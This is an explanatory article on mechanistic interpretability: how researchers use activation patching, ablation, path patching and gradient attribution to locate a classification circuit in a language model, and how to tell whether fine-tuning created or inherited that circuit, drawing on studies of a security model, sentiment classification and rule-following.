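# Locating a language model's classification circuit and testing whether fine-tuning created or inherited it

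## How a language model classifies, and what it means for fine-tuning to create or inherit the route

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Chatbots use these scores to write their replies piece by piece. Engineers also use language models as classifiers, which take in a script, a message or a film review and return one of a few labels, such as malicious or benign, or positive or negative. Many of these classifiers are general-purpose models that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts.

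Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, ask where in such a classifier the decision takes place, and whether fine-tuning built the pathway that carries it or the original model already had one. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, studied how a Cisco security model judges scripts in PowerShell, a command language that both administrators and attackers use on Windows machines. Fetterman concluded that the pathway existed before the security training, but that this training changed which commands pushed the verdict towards "malicious". Some rewritten scripts then evaded the security model but not the general-purpose Llama model tested alongside it. Anyone who wants to repair such a weakness, or catch it before release, needs to know which parts came from the original model and which from fine-tuning.

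### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then combines information from those tokens according to the weights. The MLP block transforms the information already at each position, handling each position separately.

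Neither kind of component replaces the vector at a position. Each one adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer *n* as the starting vector plus everything that the components have added since:

```
h_n = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + ... + (Attn_n + MLP_n)
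```

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer. L12H15, for example, is head 15 of layer 12. Fetterman numbers layers from zero (one of the heads that matter in that study is L0H11), so layer 12 is the thirteenth from the bottom.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

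### From scores to a label

The simplest way to get a classification from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt and compare the logits of the label words at the last token, where the answer would begin. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, read multiple-choice answers this way from the logits of the option letters and checked them against the text the models went on to write. The two agreed on 94% to 100% of prompts for the instruction-trained models they checked, and less often for models that had only been pretrained. Comparing logits is therefore a good shortcut, but the results need checking against generated text, especially for the less trained of two models.

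The alternative is an added classification head, a small extra layer that takes the final vector and returns one score per class. (It is unrelated to attention heads.) Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference*, describe fine-tuning this way, with a backbone model that extracts features from the input and a classifier that computes the prediction from them. An added head makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning created or inherited the pathway. The new layer normally starts from random numbers, so the last step of the pathway is new by construction, and the original model has no classification to compare with the fine-tuned model's, whereas with label words both models can answer the same prompt.

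For two labels, the quantity to watch is the classification margin:

```
margin = logit("malicious") - logit("benign")
```

If the logits for "malicious" and "benign" are 17.2 and 14.7, the margin is 2.5 and the verdict is "malicious"; a negative margin would mean "benign". Raising both logits by the same amount does not change the margin. If the two labels are the only candidates, the odds of "malicious" over "benign" are *e* to the power of the margin, or about 12 to 1 here.

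The margin can change even when the label does not. Across 293 pairs of scripts, Fetterman's security model had an average margin of about 4.71, or odds of 111 to 1. One intervention on its internal activations cut that to about 1.10, or 3 to 1, yet the verdict changed on only 87 of the pairs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers a measure based on the logit difference for the same reason, since an intervention can halve the difference, a substantial effect, and flip almost no answers.

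There is a second reason to like the margin. Each logit comes from multiplying the final vector by a fixed vector for that token. Call the vector for "malicious" minus the vector for "benign" *u*. Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

```
margin = u·h_0 + (u·Attn_1 + u·MLP_1) + ... + (u·Attn_n + u·MLP_n)
```

(The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which Barez and colleagues treat as little more than a rescaling for any one input.) We can therefore compute each component's direct contribution to the verdict. These contributions don't fully explain the verdict, because a head in layer 0 may contribute nothing along *u* and still supply information that a head in layer 12 needs to contribute anything. Researchers look for a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the model's graph of computations whose components and connections jointly produce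 a behaviour. A route is one pathway through the circuit, from the component that detects the evidence to the one that writes the answer.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the class, but this isn't enough to locate the circuit. The probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal activations, for instance on the residual stream after layer 12, to predict whether the input was malicious. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe and the model are separate systems, so the model may not use the information the probe found.

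*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a tiny network to show that a probe can recover a value from a hidden unit even when that unit has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden unit computes *i + j*, a second computes *i + j + k*, and a third passes on *k*. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit's value. For inputs 2, 5 and 1, the units hold 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. A probe on the first unit recovers *i + j* perfectly, but overwriting that unit with any value leaves the output at 8. Overwriting the second unit with 20 changes the output to 20.

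Overwriting is an intervention, and it settles the question the probe left open. The two common forms in language models are ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field into methods that observe a network and methods that alter it.

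A correlation can also be mistaken for a cause outside toy examples and probes. Gupta and colleagues found attention heads that attend to the letter of a wrong option when the prompt hints at it. These heads may cause the wrong answer, or they might attend to the letter because the model is already about to choose it. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the attention pattern as a description and base their causal claims on interventions.

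A causal claim requires an intervention, and a probe can also be used to make one. Elazar and colleagues (2021) argue that a probe's accuracy is no evidence for or against the model's use of the property the probe detects, an argument restated in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They remove the directions their probes rely on from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes. As a control, they remove an equal number of random directions. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways such edits can mislead. The model may still be able to recover the property that the edit was meant to erase, or the edit may damage correlated properties and change the model's behaviour that way.

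### The stages of training

The word "fine-tuning" covers several procedures, and a model on public release has often been through more than one.

- Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in general text, on a corpus that can run, according to Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, to tens of trillions of tokens. The result is a base model.
- Continued pretraining keeps the same objective but moves to a chosen body of text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe a run of this kind with a corpus of 5.1 billion tokens about cybersecurity.
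- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. People need not have written those answers: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that a model generated many of them.
- Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta applied to the Llama 3 models after supervised fine-tuning, is a common version.
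- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheap way of carrying out such training. They freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to add to them.

Some pipelines end with reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards for its answers. Models trained to follow instructions usually have "Instruct" at the end of their names.

### Four possible findings about origin

The tiny network above can also illustrate the possible origins of a route. Suppose someone trains the network further, then compares the new version with the old one on the same input of 2, 5 and 1.

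| What further training changes | New output | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the path to the output | 8 | Route inherited unchanged |
| The second unit's output weight rises from 1 to 3 | 24 | Route inherited and reweighted |
| The output weights become 1, 0, 0, so the output is now *i + j* | 7 | Inherited representation, new use |
| The third unit now computes *i − j*, and the output weights become 0, 0, 1 | −3 | Route created |

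In the last row, the new unit holds a quantity that no weighted sum of the old units could produce. In the row above it, the first unit held *i + j* all along, but nothing downstream used it.

That third finding causes the most confusion because the representation is inherited but its connection to the answer is new. A writer can correctly call the representation inherited or the whole route partly created, but should make clear which they mean. Probes are especially risky here because they read *i + j* from the first unit equally well before and after the further training. Researchers who relied on probes alone would tend to find inheritance everywhere.

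Gupta and colleagues found a good example of reweighting in real models when they studied what makes a model give up a correct answer if the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The responsible heads were already present in the pretrained models. Later training changed how strongly and under what conditions they acted. The hint's effect grew between the DPO stage and the final reinforcement-learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Most of the base models followed hints in plain text but could barely answer questions in the chat format that assistants use. Fine-tuning one of them with LoRA on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format too. If the researchers had tested the base models only in chat format, they could easily have concluded that fine-tuning created a route that the model had in fact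 inherited from pretraining.

The cleanest evidence for creation is mathematical. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple network on idealised data, that fine-tuning can produce a neuron for a feature that pretraining never contained, while leaving the older features intact. The number of examples this requires grows only in proportion to the problem's dimension *d*. The proof establishes that creation is possible, but not how often it happens in a language model with billions of weights.

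Subtracting the pretrained model from the fine-tuned one is a useful measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a response, but it can't replace the classification of cases, because it doesn't show whether the contribution is a new route or a strengthened old one. Nuti and colleagues use a method close to this. At each layer, they feed the same residual stream to the pretrained and fine-tuned versions and take the difference between the outputs as the fine-tuning component. They motivate the method with an idealised picture in which fine-tuning leaves the old circuits alone and adds new ones, so that the difference is exactly the new circuits. But the subtraction works for any two models of the same shape, whether or not that picture holds. If fine-tuning only doubled the output of an old head, the difference would equal the head's original output and would look just like a new component.

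### Inherited from which checkpoint?

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights at some point in training. Calling a route "inherited" is meaningful only if one names the checkpoint it supposedly came from. That should be the starting model, the exact checkpoint at which the fine-tuning under study began, but it is easy to pick the wrong one.

Fetterman's security model is Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, and the paper repeatedly calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its base model. Cisco's own reports give a different ancestry. Kassianik and colleagues made Foundation-Sec-8B by continued pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, the version without instruction training. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, then made the Instruct model from Foundation-Sec-8B by supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Meta separately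 made its own Instruct model from the same Llama-3.1-8B:

```
Llama-3.1-8B -> Foundation-Sec-8B -> Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct
Llama-3.1-8B -> Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
```

The two models in Fetterman's comparison are on separate branches, and their last common ancestor is Llama-3.1-8B. If both contain the same route, it was most likely already in that ancestor, but the comparison alone can't rule out that each branch built or completed the route independently. The answer may also depend on which earlier model is used as the reference point. Weerawardhena and colleagues deliberately relied on their base model's pretraining to teach security knowledge, so a route that arose during continued pretraining would count as created relative to Llama-3.1-8B but inherited relative to Foundation-Sec-8B.

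Even "present after pretraining" can be too vague about when a route formed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public intermediate checkpoints, through a pretraining run of about 4 trillion tokens, which ends with a short annealing stage on some 51 billion tokens of curated data. During annealing, accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on a set of easy science questions, and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about copying colours. The paper tentatively suggests that this happened because the curated data leans towards the kind of task in the tests. A route described as inherited from pretraining could therefore have formed in the last one or two per cent of it, on data much like fine-tuning data.

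Model developers can make it easier to test for inheritance by naming the checkpoints they started from. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on two models for Southeast Asian languages, gives the full names of the two NVIDIA checkpoints from which the models' continued pretraining began. Only the smaller checkpoint has "Base" in its name, so anyone studying inheritance in the larger model would first have to find out what training its checkpoint had already received.

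Naming the checkpoint still leaves a different claim that people often run together with inheritance, namely that the route would not have arisen without pretraining. Zheng and colleagues define the effect of pretraining as a difference between two predictions:

```
effect = P(answer | pretrained, then fine-tuned)
       - P(answer | randomly initialised, then fine-tuned)
```

This compares the fine-tuned model with one that was never pretrained, whereas a claim of inheritance compares it with its own starting model. The two comparisons can disagree in either direction. If a single keyword identifies the class, the starting model may already contain a route that responds to it, even though the fine-tuning data might have been enough to build one from a random start. Conversely, fine-tuning may create a route that was absent from the starting model but that it could build only because pretraining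 had supplied the right representations, as in the third row of the table. Interventions on the two existing models provide evidence about whether each contains the route, but testing whether the route depends on pretraining requires training another model from a random start. Even then, the formula of Zheng and colleagues compares answers, and two networks can give the same answer by different routes.

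## Patching and ablation inside one model

Researchers have to find a route in at least one model before they can ask where it came from. They usually begin with whole layers, then narrow the search to single heads and the connections between them. Their main tool is activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how far the classification margin moves.

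### Building matched pairs

Patching needs two inputs that belong to different classes but are otherwise as alike as possible. Suppose a classifier labels one-line scripts. One script downloads a file and runs it, and another downloads the same file and displays it. If the scripts have the same number of tokens and differ only in one command, every activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other, and the difference between the margins must come from that command.

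The choice of prompt pair determines which components patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. If the activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, patching instead locates the components that handle language, and may miss those that recall the fact because both prompts need them. Similarly, if every malicious script in a collection were longer than its benign partner, patching could find components that track length. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts while exploring and a wider range of prompts when checking a finished circuit.

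The choice of which words to change in a prompt can affect which attention heads patching detects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The margin here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". They found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and called them name movers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, later patched heads on the same task. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of patching they tried detected all three.

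Instead of pairing inputs, some studies make the second input by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a real counterpart is available. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a similar name did. On the "Mary and John" task, the name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap they attended to the other name in the same way, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. The noise apparently disrupted the heads themselves as well as hiding the information.

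### From whole layers to single connections

The search starts with two ordinary runs, one for each script. The researcher stores every activation and both margins. In an invented example, the margin is +4 for the malicious script and −2 for the benign one. The researcher then runs the benign script again, but replaces the residual stream after one layer, at one token position, with the vector stored from the malicious run. The later layers run unchanged on the altered vector and produce a new margin.

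The run that supplies the activation is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. Recovery, *R*, places the new margin on a scale between the two original ones:

```
R = (patched margin - recipient margin) / (donor margin - recipient margin)
```

If the patch raises the benign run's margin from −2 to +1, *R* is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. An *R* of 0 means the patch had no effect on the margin, and an *R* of 1 means the recipient has the donor's margin. *R* can fall below 0 if the patch moves the margin away from the donor's, or exceed 1 if the patch overshoots.

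Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of *R* values. Before the first layer, only the position of the differing command can have an effect, since nothing has moved the information yet. After the last layer, only the final token matters, and *R* there is 1 because that vector alone produces the logits. In between, attention heads carry the information across in the layers where the effect fades at the command and appears at the final token.

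Researchers also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which a patch changes the label. It is easy to understand but depends on the starting margins. With margins of +4 and −2, the label flips once *R* passes a third, but with +4 and −4, *R* must pass a half. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that any patch that just damages the model will seem to help. If a patch damaged the benign run so badly that both labels became equally likely, the margin would rise from −2 to 0 and *R* would be 0.33. They suggest looking at the two logits separately. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against this by counting a flip only if the two labels together keep at least 30% of the probability.

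Next, the researcher separately patches the output of each attention head and MLP block at the layers and positions that matter. Patching several neighbouring layers together makes the effects look larger. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only if the single layers show little effect.

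Patching many heads at once also requires a control that patches other heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, copied the outputs of 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples of a simple pattern into a prompt with none. The model's accuracy at continuing the pattern rose from 1% to 56%. Patching random heads from outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%, so the gain didn't come just from disturbing the network.

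The last step is to test connections. Patching head A changes the input of every later component, so if heads A and B both matter, this doesn't show whether A works through B. Path patching changes A's output only in the input that B receives:

```
B's new input = B's old input - A's recipient output + A's donor output
```

Other components still receive A's old output, and the model recomputes whatever depends on B. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, also let the change pass through MLP blocks on the way to B, but not through other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching gives the same result whether A influences the answer only through B, or writes the answer itself while B reads A's output and strengthens the signal. Patching the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

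Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the connection from each head to the output, which led them to the name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend and found four, in layers 7 and 8, that steer them away from the repeated name. They traced what those four depend on, added some heads with minor roles, and ended with a circuit of 26 heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this backward search. Its algorithm tests the connections into the output, keeps those that matter, and repeats the test on the components they come from.

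### Copying evidence in and taking it out

All the patches in the script example so far copied malicious evidence into the benign run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the verdict. Noising instead copies a benign activation into the malicious run. This removes evidence and tests whether the component is necessary for the verdict, and neither test's result implies the other's.

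Calling a patched component "sufficient" can mislead, because its activation includes everything that earlier components contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching only the neuron's activation restores the answer, even though the model could not have computed that activation without the head.

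An invented example with two heads shows how far the results of the two tests can diverge. Heads A and B are the only components whose outputs differ between the malicious and benign runs in a way that affects the margin, and neither head reads the other's output. The table gives the margin for each combination, first for a network in which either head suffices and then for one that needs both.

| Heads with malicious evidence | Margin if either head suffices | Margin if both are required |
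|---|---|---|
| Neither (the benign run) | −2 | −2 |
| A only | +3.4 | −1.7 |
| B only | +3.7 | −1.4 |
| Both (the malicious run) | +4 | +4 |

In the network where either head suffices, copying A into the benign run raises the margin from −2 to +3.4, so *R* is 5.4/6, or 0.90. Removing A from the malicious run leaves B in place, and the margin falls only to +3.7, a loss of 0.3 out of a gap of 6, or 5%. Removing B lowers the margin by only 10% of the gap, so a researcher who tried only removal would probably rule out A and then B too. Removing both would lower the margin to −2.

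The network that needs both heads shows the opposite pattern. Copying A into the benign run raises the margin only to −1.7, an *R* of 0.05, while removing A from the malicious run lowers the margin to −1.4, a 90% loss, and flips the label. A researcher who tried only copying would therefore miss both heads.

Automated searches have this problem too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how it arises when a search copies in evidence one component at a time and two components, A and B, are both required. Copying in A doesn't change the margin, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves the donor's value in place. Copying in B then makes the margin jump, because A's evidence is already there, so the search keeps only B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines the circuits found by removing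 evidence and by copying it in. Removal finds components that are required together and those whose contributions add up, and copying finds the interchangeable ones.

Real networks can show a similar split. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B, a small base model, eight worked examples that all had the same label, which was wrong for the test item. Accuracy fell to zero. Copying the outputs of four heads from a matched prompt with properly labelled examples recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. The best of those heads alone recovered only 16.7%. Yet when Liu zeroed heads that seemed to promote the wrong label, including that best one, the model kept giving the wrong label. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the two tests used different sets of heads and different replacement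 values, and zeroing also lowered accuracy on the properly labelled prompts.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing a component means replacing its output, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. When that other input is the matched partner, resample ablation is the same as noising.

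The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose a head adds 1.8 to the margin on malicious scripts and 0.2 on benign ones, with an average of 1.0. If we ablate it during a malicious run and look only at its direct contribution, the margin falls by 1.8 when we substitute zeros, 0.8 when we substitute the mean, and 1.6 when we substitute the benign partner's value. The last figure equals the difference between the head's contributions to the two classes. Zero ablation gives a larger figure because it also removes the 0.2 that the head adds regardless of class. Mean ablation gives half the difference because the average includes malicious scripts.

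Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those would have kept the information that the circuit uses.

A mean activation, like a zero, may be a value the model never produces on any real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* cites this weakness as the argument for resampling, where every replacement comes from an actual run. Resampling removes only what differs between the two inputs, so the result depends on the quality of the pair. Removing only those differences is usually what we want when the question is about one distinction between two classes.

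### Cheaper estimates from gradients

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so patching every head individually takes a manageable 1,024 runs per pair. But the heads have more than half a million possible connections to heads in later layers, and patching those one by one on hundreds of pairs is rarely practical.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and then computes the gradient of the recipient's margin, which gives the rate at which the margin would change if each activation changed slightly. For an activation *a*, the estimate is

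```
estimated change in margin = (a_donor - a_recipient) · (gradient of the margin with respect to a)
```

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It is accurate if the margin changes linearly as the activation moves from the recipient's value to the donor's, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the margin climbs steadily from −2 to +4 as an activation rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat as the activation rises to 1. The true effect is 6, but the slope at 0 is 12, so the estimate is 12. Using the gradient at 1, where the curve is flat, would give an estimate of 0.

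Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the way. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, used this method to find circuits in language models that take audio as well as text and answer a question with A or B. Their score for a component *v* is

```
score(v) = (a_donor - a_recipient) · (1/K) × [sum over k = 1..K of the gradient at e_k]
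e_k = e_recipient + (k/K) × (e_donor - e_recipient)
```

where *e* stands for the vectors of the input tokens and *K* is 5. They take the steps between the two inputs, not between the activations of one component, so the same five gradient computations serve every component in the model. In the flat-topped example, if the activation moves in step with the input, the five slopes are 12, 12, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 4.8, which is much closer to 6 than either 12 or 0.

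Edge attribution applies the idea to connections. The score for the connection from A to B is the difference between A's outputs on the donor and recipient inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the margin with respect to B's input. Edge attribution with integrated gradients averages that gradient over the interpolated inputs. Both methods only rank connections, so researchers still have to intervene on the top-ranked ones to see whether they form a working circuit.

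### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test a candidate circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. Wang and colleagues define three criteria for this test. In their definitions, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F(X)* is the average margin when only the components in *X* are left intact.

- **Faithfulness** requires *F(C)* to be close to *F(M)*. Their circuit had a margin 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.
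- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set *K* of components in *C*, the difference |*F(C* without *K)* − *F(M* without *K)*| should be small.
- **Minimality** requires every component to matter in some circumstances. For each component *v* in *C*, there should be a set *K* such that, once *K* has gone, removing *v* as well changes the circuit's margin noticeably.

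The network in which either head suffices shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit containing only head A looks good by either measure. Its margin of +3.4 is 85% of the full model's, or 0.90 on the recovery scale, which suits a classifier better because the fully ablated model has a margin of −2, not 0. But the circuit is clearly incomplete. If *K* is head A, removing *K* lowers the circuit's margin to −2 and the model's only to +3.7, a difference of 5.7. Adding B makes the circuit complete, and both heads pass the minimality test. For instance, once B is removed, removing A lowers the margin from +3.4 to −2.

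The circuit of Wang and colleagues did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. When they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with the same role, from both the circuit and the model, the two margins stayed close. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left the margins 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original margin. Part of the difficulty is self-repair, since disabling all three name movers reduced the model's margin by only 5% because backup heads took over.

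Testing every possible set is impractical for all but the smallest circuits, and many studies test only faithfulness. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, rank components by the effect of patching each one, then add them in order, largest effect first, until the circuit accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Cho and colleagues choose the smallest circuit that scores above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components they ranked in one model and 10% in another. Such a threshold is hard to interpret without the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%.

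Faithfulness tests catch bad circuits, particularly ones researchers picked by gradients alone. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that each contain 5% of GPT-2's connections, selected by plain edge attribution for several versions of the "Mary and John" task. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 even on the kind of sentence used to find them, so none came close to reproducing the model's behaviour.

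### A search on film reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) carried out most of these steps on a two-class task in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 small and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, all very small by today's standards. The prompts followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with an adjective and verb that were both positive or both negative. Each prompt had a partner of the same length with the opposite sentiment.

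By patching connections and examining attention patterns, Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, sentiment reaches the final token by two pathways. Two heads in layer 7 collect the sentiment and write it at the last occurrence of "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads read it both from there and directly from the adjective and verb, then write the answer at the final token. The whole circuit has nine heads.

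Patching the circuit's activity at the adjective and verb flipped the predicted sentiment in 97% of cases and reduced the margin by 75%. These figures are consistent if the drop is a share of the gap between the two prompts' margins, since a drop of half would then bring the margin to about zero. Patching only along a single direction in activation space that separates positive from negative inputs flipped 58.3% of predictions and reduced the margin by 54.8%. This direction therefore accounts for most of the circuit's effect, but a substantial part lies outside it.

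The larger Pythia model stored sentiment at commas. Tigges and colleagues gave it short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of them feels about an invitation. They patched the phrases that state each person's preference, holding the attention patterns fixed so that attention couldn't shift to other tokens. Patching whole phrases reduced the margin by 75%, patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. A search restricted to the emotional words would have missed about half of the effect.

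The researchers tested this on real film reviews, using only those that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction from the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information at the commas. The account of the circuit is less complete, because the researchers studied almost only attention heads and left the MLP blocks largely unexplored.

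### Separating the test from the answer

Even with these controls, the malicious and benign scripts in a matched pair differ in both their evidence and their answer. If copying a layer's activation flips the label, the layer might represent the judgement that the script is malicious or already represent the word "malicious". Thavarasa and Sukumar found a way to distinguish the two.

They gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. In the recipient run the number passes the test, so the answer is "dog". They then copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from three other prompts. Two of these swap the rule, so that a number above 5 calls for "cat":

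| Donor prompt | Number passes? | Donor's answer | Result if the layer holds the test result | Result if the layer holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, small number | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, large number | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, small number | No | dog | cat | dog |

The original-rule donor is an ordinary matched partner and produces "cat" under both possibilities, so only the swapped-rule donors can distinguish between them.

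In the English prompts for Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, the swapped-rule donor with a large number never flipped the answer from layer 20 to layer 22, while the one with a small number flipped it at least 97% of the time. The last token therefore holds the result of the test at these layers. The pattern reversed abruptly at layer 23, with flip rates of 99% for the large number and 0% for the small one, so by then the last token holds the answer itself. Patching at the position of the number had its strongest effect around layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The model seems to evaluate the condition at the number, move the result to the last token and only then turn it into a word.

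Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment with three models and six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they found a layer where the small-number donor flipped at least 60% of answers and the large-number donor at most 20%, a standard they had fixed beforehand. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% and would have passed at a slightly earlier layer. The handover from the test result to the answer was more gradual in the other two models. In Qwen3-8B, the test result was clearest at layer 23 and the answer took over at layer 30.

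Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a component that chooses the answer whatever the two labels are. At the layer where the answer first appears, they trained a small set of directions that could switch the answer between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly. The same directions switched "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases in any of the three models. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. They were tied to those particular words, but would have looked like a general mechanism for choosing between answers if only the original pair had been tested.

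For a classifier that takes its label words from the prompt, one could use the same design by swapping which word stands for "malicious". The experiment locates stages of the computation, but not the full set of heads and connections behind them. Thavarasa and Sukumar also didn't copy activations between rules with different thresholds, where the same number can pass one test and fail the other. That would show more directly that the middle layers hold the result of the test and not some trace of the number.

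## How far a located circuit can be trusted

Patching and ablation change part of a model, which also affects how the rest of the network behaves. A result can therefore be reproducible and still describe the altered model better than the intact one. When comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model, an error that affects both equally may do little harm, but one that affects only one of them can make an inherited circuit look as if fine-tuning created it, or the reverse.

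### Components that compensate for a missing one

GPT-2 small barely suffered when Wang and colleagues disabled its three name movers, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair with a toy model, and contrasts it with another process that looks the same under ablation. One component writes *x*, which normally equals an input *u*, and a later component adds *f*:

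```
output = x + f

self-repair:  f = 0 while x = u, but f = u once x changes
erasure:      f = -x always
```

If *u* is 2, ablating the first component by setting *x* to 0 leaves the output at 2 under self-repair and at 0 under erasure. The output doesn't change in either case, even though the first component had been supplying all of it under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair throughout, but it was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, and on some the model overcorrected. They identified two mechanisms. One, which they call anti-erasure, involves small sets of neurons. The other is the normalisation step before the logits, which works without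 a backup component.

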